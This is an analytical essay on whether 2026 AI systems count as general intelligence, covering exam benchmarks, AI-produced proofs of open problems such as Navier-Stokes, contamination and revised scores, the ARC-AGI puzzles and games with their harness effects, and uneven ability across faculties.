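Gilestro's question is also useful to put to those who believe general intelligence is already here. What would a system have to fail at before they conceded that it was not general? If every failure only lowers the system's level, no evidence could count against their claim, just as none could count against Vannacci's denial. A sensible answer would depend on how the failures are distributed. Scattered mistakes in subjects that a system otherwise handles well affect only its level, like the gaps in an educated person's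 knowledge. But a system that cannot retain anything it learns from one month to the next lacks that ability entirely, so its failure is not just a matter of level.

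## Exam-style benchmarks and open research problems

AI companies usually support their claims about a new model with scores on exam-style benchmarks, which have an answer key. By late 2026, the best models answered almost every question correctly on several of these benchmarks. They had also begun to solve research problems that nobody had solved before.

### How an exam for AI works

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from abstract algebra to classical languages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025, after collecting questions from nearly a thousand specialists. The two organizations tried each proposed question on the leading models of the time and rejected any the models could answer. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer, such as a number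 or a name. Another language model compares each response with the answer key, and the score is the percentage it marks correct.

Choosing questions this way guaranteed low scores at first. It also let in questions with wrong answer keys, because a good model will seem to fail them. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. A perfect system would therefore probably score well below 100%, but nobody knows how far below.

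FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, covers only mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports 338 problems, of which the 43 hardest make up Tier 4. The model can reason at length and run Python code, but it must submit a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. It gets one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. This makes marking quick and objective, but nobody reads the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores the same as a good argument.

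FrontierMath also had errors. Epoch AI found them in 42% of the problems and released a second version in June 2026. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025, solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in a single run. All the models tested up to then had together solved only nine. The later scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of September 2026. "With tools" means the model can search the web and run code.

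| Benchmark | Late 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro), 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | About 50% | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Epoch AI has published two of the 43 Tier 4 problems and tests models on the other 41, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. The 2025 scores come from the first version of the test, whose errors probably lowered them, but most of the improvement is real. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, GPT-5 Pro would have solved only six of the remaining 29, or about a fifth.

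FrontierMath Tier 4 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are now saturated. All six models in OpenAI's table score between 92% and 96% on GPQA Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam still separates the models, but Astra scores below three of Anthropic's models on it. Anyone using one of these scores to measure general intelligence would have to explain why another benchmark ranks the systems differently.

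### From olympiads to open problems

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit and without human help, and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's own markers graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its model's. Olympiad proofs are a better test than numerical answers because the marker reads the whole argument. But the problems are written for school students, and the organisers already have solutions.

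In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof, which had ten research problems. OpenAI published attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that expert feedback suggested at least five were probably correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI's researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning.

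Three months later an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that some arrangements exceed that rate. Nine outside mathematicians verified the 18-page proof. OpenAI has disclosed little about how its staff ran the model or how many attempts it took, so the result is weaker evidence of the model's reliability than of its ability.

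A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July. Smithsonian Magazine credits it to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with one of the company's models. The conjecture says that if a polynomial function from a space to itself changes the volume of every small region by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial function can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but extremely unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

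The most famous result came on November 20, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Alpöge posted no paper, only a four-page note and a large amount of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

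The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the 17 million lines of code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the release.

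Alpöge guided Claude for months, though he said it far outpaced him near the end. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is a much greater achievement, but OpenAI's results are better evidence that AI can do mathematics without an expert.

### The Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Two are claims that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, and the other two are claims that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

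If the force can be anything, it is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and define the force as whatever makes the equations balance. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that the hard part is keeping the force smooth. The separate terms in the equations become infinite, so they have to cancel almost perfectly. OpenAI's proof starts with a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster. This vortex alone would need a force that also becomes infinite, so the proof adds small, rapid oscillations whose average effect cancels the bad part of the force. It then adds many further corrections to remove the errors that the oscillations introduce.

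OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a project in which staff chose the problem and managed the search, while agents did the mathematics. After hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, the staff set an internal model to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. They gave the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group with some 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

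Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows from an infinite sequence of ever finer layers. But OpenAI's method does more than fill a gap in theirs. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) distinguishes those layers from OpenAI's oscillations, which supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks.

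There was also a dispute about training data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used Codex for some of his work with Alpöge on closely related problems. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and did not get an answer, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI says that its staff and agents saw none of the pair's unpublished work, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The model may have learned something useful from them, which matters for credit, but it could not have copied the whole answer because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of an easier version.

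The proof has held up. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, first wrote a two-part explanation of it, for which they claimed no original contribution. On November 27 they published a shorter proof of the same result, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). People outside OpenAI therefore understand this argument well enough to improve it, which is not yet true of the Riemann proof.

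OpenAI's proof solves the version of the problem that the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote down, but not the version without an outside force that, according to Scientific American, many experts have in mind. Lei and Ren note that Alpöge and Buckmaster have since announced a breakdown without a force. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication and a wait of at least two years before the prize can be awarded, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it.

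### Whose achievement counts?

Five days before the Navier-Stokes announcement, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era at the launch of Astra. But the proof came from another model, which OpenAI says is significantly more capable than Astra. Astra only formalised the existing proof. AGI Society objected to treating the proof as support for Brockman's claim, because an ability shown by several AI systems together is not necessarily an ability of Astra.

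AGI Society is right. A university may employ people who can perform heart surgery and people who can translate Sanskrit without employing anyone who can do both. Similarly, the olympiad medals, the Navier-Stokes proof, the Riemann proof and Astra's skill with a computer screen do not show that any one system has all those abilities. The internal model may well be able to do everything Astra can, since the same company trained it later, but outsiders have not been able to test this.

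It is reasonable to treat the 10,000 agents as a single system, because they were copies of one model sharing notes through one harness. But the system's cost is then the cost of all 10,000, which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. An ordinary user who pays for one agent gets something much less capable.

OpenAI says that Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the best previous figure was 240. This is an advance, though on a smaller scale.

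### Why a high score can mislead

The most familiar worry about benchmarks is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into the training data. A model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. Keeping the questions private is the usual protection, but it isn't always complete. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro. Over two runs, the model solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the other 28 (about 11%). Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. The numbers are small, but Astra's result is also evidence against contamination. It missed only one problem in the whole set, so it must have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch AI still withholds.

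Contamination is a more plausible explanation of Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had already seen some of these flaws, so it built a second version of the benchmark from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and there is no way to tell how much of the drop comes from this. Either way, the 100% overstates how well Astra would do against a new flaw.

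A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems in the style of a benchmark without ever using its questions. Scores may then rise much faster than the ability people take them to measure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's records more to heavily optimised prompts than to general intelligence. Prompts alone are unlikely to explain 40 correct answers to research-level problems, but Astra's gains do look narrow. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. Astra scored 61 on it, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

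Exams leave out anything that is hard to mark. A program must be able to check every FrontierMath answer against a key, which excludes choosing a worthwhile problem, inventing a useful definition or explaining an idea to a colleague, all of which are a large part of a mathematician's work. The same restriction applies in other subjects. A medical test can easily include a question about a drug's side effects, but not the conversation in which a doctor learns that the patient has stopped taking it.

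Poor construct validity can be hard to notice because a test's name suggests what it measures. For example, Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% on OpenAI's internal "hallucination benchmark" but 51% on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test. Both figures may be accurate because the tests are different, but a reader who sees only the first will think Astra almost never makes things up.

Finally, the developer often runs the test and reports the score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of Astra's launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five sets of figures after publishing it. The table gives one example from each set, with the figures OpenAI's page showed later.

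| Figure | First version | A few hours later | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Astra on a coding benchmark | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on a healthcare benchmark | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

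OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. They also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions its hallucination test contains.

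The changes do not show a consistent attempt to make Astra look better. Some of them helped Anthropic's models, and the three largest were eventually reversed. They do show that small differences in scores are weak evidence. On a test with 41 problems, Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four answers. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any level of effort, which may be better than what a user gets.

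### Problems without an answer key

These doubts are much weaker for problems that were still open, such as the Navier-Stokes problem, because no developer could have trained a model on the solution. The systems did use known techniques, but so do human mathematicians. It also matters much less who reported the result, because anyone with a computer can check a Lean proof.

But a famous proof does not show how often the system fails. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and solved one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the success rate. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were important, difficult and unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

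Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

The same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath, so a nearly perfect score on very hard questions with known answers is a poor guide to success in research. The comparison slightly understates Astra's ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be an enormous task in itself. The 18-page unit distance proof took 1.2 million lines. Most professional mathematicians would also solve none of Bloom's problems in three days, so a 3% success rate is remarkable by human standards, even though Astra still fails on most of the problems.

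The remaining sceptical argument is that these results are all in mathematics, where feedback is unusually clear. An agent that writes a proof in Lean can find out immediately whether it works and try again thousands of times, and only one attempt has to succeed. In the First Proof challenge, without such a check, OpenAI was confident in a proof that turned out to be wrong. Most work also lacks a quick, reliable test. A company that tries 10,000 strategies for entering a new market cannot run a program to find the good one, and it may not know for years whether it chose well.

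The mathematical results show depth in one subject by any reasonable standard, but they are much weaker evidence of breadth, because a system could prove theorems at this level and still be unable to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

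## Tests of learning in unfamiliar settings

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system learns, not how much skill it already has. To compare learning efficiency, a tester has to choose tasks that nobody could have practised and that need only knowledge everyone shares.

The ARC-AGI tasks rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist when they move. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) notes that children usually have this knowledge before the age of four. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge. Each has its own rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private the tasks it uses for official scores.

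### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 version of the test, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. Each grid measures up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and fill in the result, and gets two attempts.

In a made-up example, each starting grid has several grey shapes and one coloured cell in the corner. In the first pair, the corner cell is red and the biggest shape turns red. In the second, the corner cell is blue and the biggest shape turns blue. The biggest shape is also the tallest in both pairs, so the rule could depend on height. But in the third pair, the tallest shape is a thin line that stays grey, while a squat block with more cells changes colour, so the rule must depend on the number of cells. People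 take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

These puzzles were hard for AI for five years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did better at most other things, but models improved little on these puzzles until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

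ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in each puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle, and the average person solves 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in April 2025, the month Tyler Cowen called it AGI. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% by itself and 54% with software from the company Poetiq that had the model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. The software raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026 without such software (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

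### Practice on similar puzzles

Even when a test's puzzles are private, a developer can train a model on imitations of them, and with ARC-AGI this is easy to automate. A model can invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, a program can check the solutions, and the developer can train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After a few million rounds, few of the private puzzles will be truly unfamiliar to the model.

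Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize think something like this has happened, though they cannot tell whether any company did it deliberately. Their best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but its reasoning included the phrases "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours for those digits. This shows that the model had learned the format, but it could have done so from the public puzzles, which had been online since 2019, without Google training it on millions of imitations.

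Small specialised programs give a better reason for caution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Opus 4.5 scored about the same a year earlier, although not on exactly the same puzzles. Nobody would call the small network generally intelligent, so an ARC-AGI-2 score is much better evidence of general ability when a system gets it without special preparation. The same caution applies to the score of 91.25% from the purpose-built system that won Yi-Chia Chen the benchmark's grand prize in December 2026, which EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports.

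### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

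One of the 25 public games, code-named cd82, shows the player a bucket, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. A player who presses keys at random soon learns that one rotates the bucket and another dips it in the paint. The player then has to guess that the small picture is a target to copy, and that the bucket's position determines which side gets painted. After that, the player only has to plan the right sequence of turns and dips. ARC Prize tested this game on 11 people, and eight completed all six levels.

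The leading models of spring 2026 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for games it knew, including ones about falling sand. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did. It kept using that theory on the second level, where the theory no longer worked, and got stuck.

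### How the scoring works

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the number of moves as well as the number of levels completed. ARC Prize calculates the score for each completed level as

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

and caps it at 115%. Only actions in the game count as moves, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. Later levels have more weight. The table shows an invented five-level game.

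| Level | Weight | Human moves | AI moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 475, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives about 32%, even though the AI finished four of the five levels. A further cap prevents it from making up for the unfinished level by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

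ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves to penalise trial and error. This suits a test of learning efficiency but makes low scores easy to misread. An AI that completed every level with five times as many moves as a person would score only 4%. When newspapers reported that the best models scored below 1%, many readers probably mistook the score for the share of games solved.

### The human baseline

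To find out how many moves people need to finish its games, ARC Prize invited nearly 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. Most games had about ten players each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

At launch, ARC Prize compared the AI with the second-best person on each level. Critics objected that the second-best of ten players does not represent an ordinary person. In April ARC Prize switched to the median player, mainly because one lucky choice could make a player's move count unusually low. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the combined effect of this change and a higher cap on each level at only half a percentage point, so the old baseline was not the main reason for the models' low scores.

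ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or about 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% under the official formula.

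The median also leaves out anyone who did not complete the level, so on difficult levels the AI is compared with the better players. This makes the standard higher than "median person" suggests. But people may also have used more moves than they needed, because their bonus was for finishing and pressing a key is often quicker than working out what it will do.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The table shows some of the main scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the public cannot see but which ARC Prize has to send to AI companies' servers during testing. The standard harness gives every model the same basic software, while the provider's adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer.

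| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
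| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the perfect score. The earliest scores are not quite comparable with the later ones. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reproduces ARC Prize's posts from June, says that ARC Prize had changed its instructions to encourage models to write notes but, because of the cost, had not retested the six earlier models. The new instructions may have contributed to the rise from 0.5% to 81.2%, but they can't explain it alone.

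Astra also played efficiently. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once the leading models worked out how a game operated, they usually played about as efficiently as people or better, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, in which a phrase such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded where the player was, what it carried and which way it faced.

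This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can learn something unfamiliar as efficiently as people do. But it covers only learning during the game. Chollet's definition also takes into account a system's prior experience, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice Astra had on similar games. People who grew up with video games have had some practice too, but they have seen far less data than a language model is trained on.

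Counting moves also leaves out how much money each attempt costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. In September 2026, paying people to learn the games was still much cheaper than running AI, though the price of AI may fall quickly.

### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI researchers Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders had already shown in July how much the harness could affect a score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and the short notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

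Sol had been choosing each move without access to its earlier private reasoning. Bigio and Sanders turned on two features that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

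ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to Astra's score with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. This suggests that Astra could work out the games easily enough but, with the standard harness, mainly struggled to keep track of what it had worked out. Even with no reasoning effort, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from how the adapter handles long histories.

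ARC Prize had good reason to exclude harness results from its official leaderboard when the benchmark came out, because a programmer can put much of the solution into the harness. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later described a harness that made models write each game's rules as a program and check it against what had happened so far. Models using it scored about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones and available to anyone who wants to design software around them.

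Chollet distinguished these harnesses from OpenAI's settings in a response that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software that was custom-made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer, as long as ARC Prize reports them and their cost. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

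In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard using one graphics card and no internet connection. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which would be sensible in almost any unfamiliar setting. But Frieder tuned the system for the competition, so its score is better evidence of good engineering than of general intelligence.

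### The model or the whole system?

The harness clearly contributed to Astra's score, but most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the model, because Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features on easier games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore overstates the harness's role in its title.

The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, and the adapter is better for comparing AI with people. On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points. ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and they would surely have done worse if they couldn't. The adapter is also closer to what customers use, since OpenAI's own products have both features. Chollet's definition of AGI concerns what a system can learn, so it would be odd to exclude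 the system's memory.

The 62.7% score still reflects a weakness in judging what is important. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which gives it all the information it needs and leaves it to decide what to write down. Astra often failed to preserve something it needed later, which could matter in a job where one worker has to hand over to another. But the score doesn't show that Astra can't learn a new game, because it learned nearly all of them with an ordinary working memory.

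### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, ARC Prize published its human results and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Using Chollet's definition, it argued that AI was not AGI because it could not learn these games, while ordinary people could.

The conclusion was reasonable, but the harness results make the evidence for it look weaker. Software that kept deleting what the models had learned probably caused some of the failures that ARC Prize attributed to an inability to learn. It didn't cause all of them, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester in July, with both memory features on.

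Astra closed that gap in September, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Its main reason was that the games are a small and tidy part of what people can learn. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. They are also closed-ended, so each level has a fixed goal that the player either reaches or doesn't. When someone learns to manage a team or care for a sick relative, the same action can have different results, nobody announces when the task is complete, and a mistake may not become obvious for months.

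To critics, this looks like changing the standard after models meet it. ARC-AGI-2 appeared a few months after o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 replaced ARC-AGI-2 when models caught up, and a fourth version is due in early 2027. ARC Prize had also promised on its website that people could declare AGI achieved when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and Astra had done that by ARC Prize's own measure of efficiency.

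The charge is only partly fair. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent this condition after seeing Astra's result. It is also consistent to treat failure as stronger evidence than success, because an ability can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. And the definition behind all three benchmarks has stayed the same since 2019, even though the tests have changed. The website's promise was careless, however, because it left out the requirement that the system match people at learning in general, not just at learning one kind of game.

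Chollet gave a clearer standard in December 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize keeps making new tests to find such tasks. Repeated failure to find any would count against its position, but one failed attempt proves little, because the designers may not have thought of the right task.

ARC-AGI-4 could greatly strengthen the charge that the standard for AGI keeps changing. Faisal reports that its tasks will require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. If ordinary people find those tasks easy and AI doesn't, ARC Prize will have found another real gap between human and AI ability. If most people fail them too, it will have replaced Chollet's standard with a harder one.

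## Uneven ability: scoring systems across many faculties

An AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person and still remember nothing about it the next day. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find no harder. A jagged system has no single level of ability to compare with a person's, so whether it counts as AGI depends on how one weighs its strengths against its weaknesses.

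The description of AI ability as "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants realistic tasks to do with AI. The AI substantially improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In April 2025 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, used "jagged AGI" for models such as o3.

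Gans adds that the weak spots are hard to see from outside. If everyone knows a colleague is bad at statistics, somebody else can do the statistics. A model with the same average ability is harder to use if nobody can tell in advance which tasks it will get wrong.

Unevenness between tasks is not the only kind. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists others from earlier research, including larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks and models whose accuracy falls when they reason for longer. But the dispute about AGI is mostly about differences between abilities, and measuring those requires choosing which abilities to test.

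### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over about a century by looking at which mental tests people tend to do well on together. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, adapted the theory into ten abilities worth ten points each. A score of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult in all ten, which is how they define AGI.

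| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
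| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

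Each ability has several parts. For memory retrieval, GPT-5 earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations. It earned its three points for speed by reading, writing and doing arithmetic quickly, and got nothing for reaction time or using a mouse.

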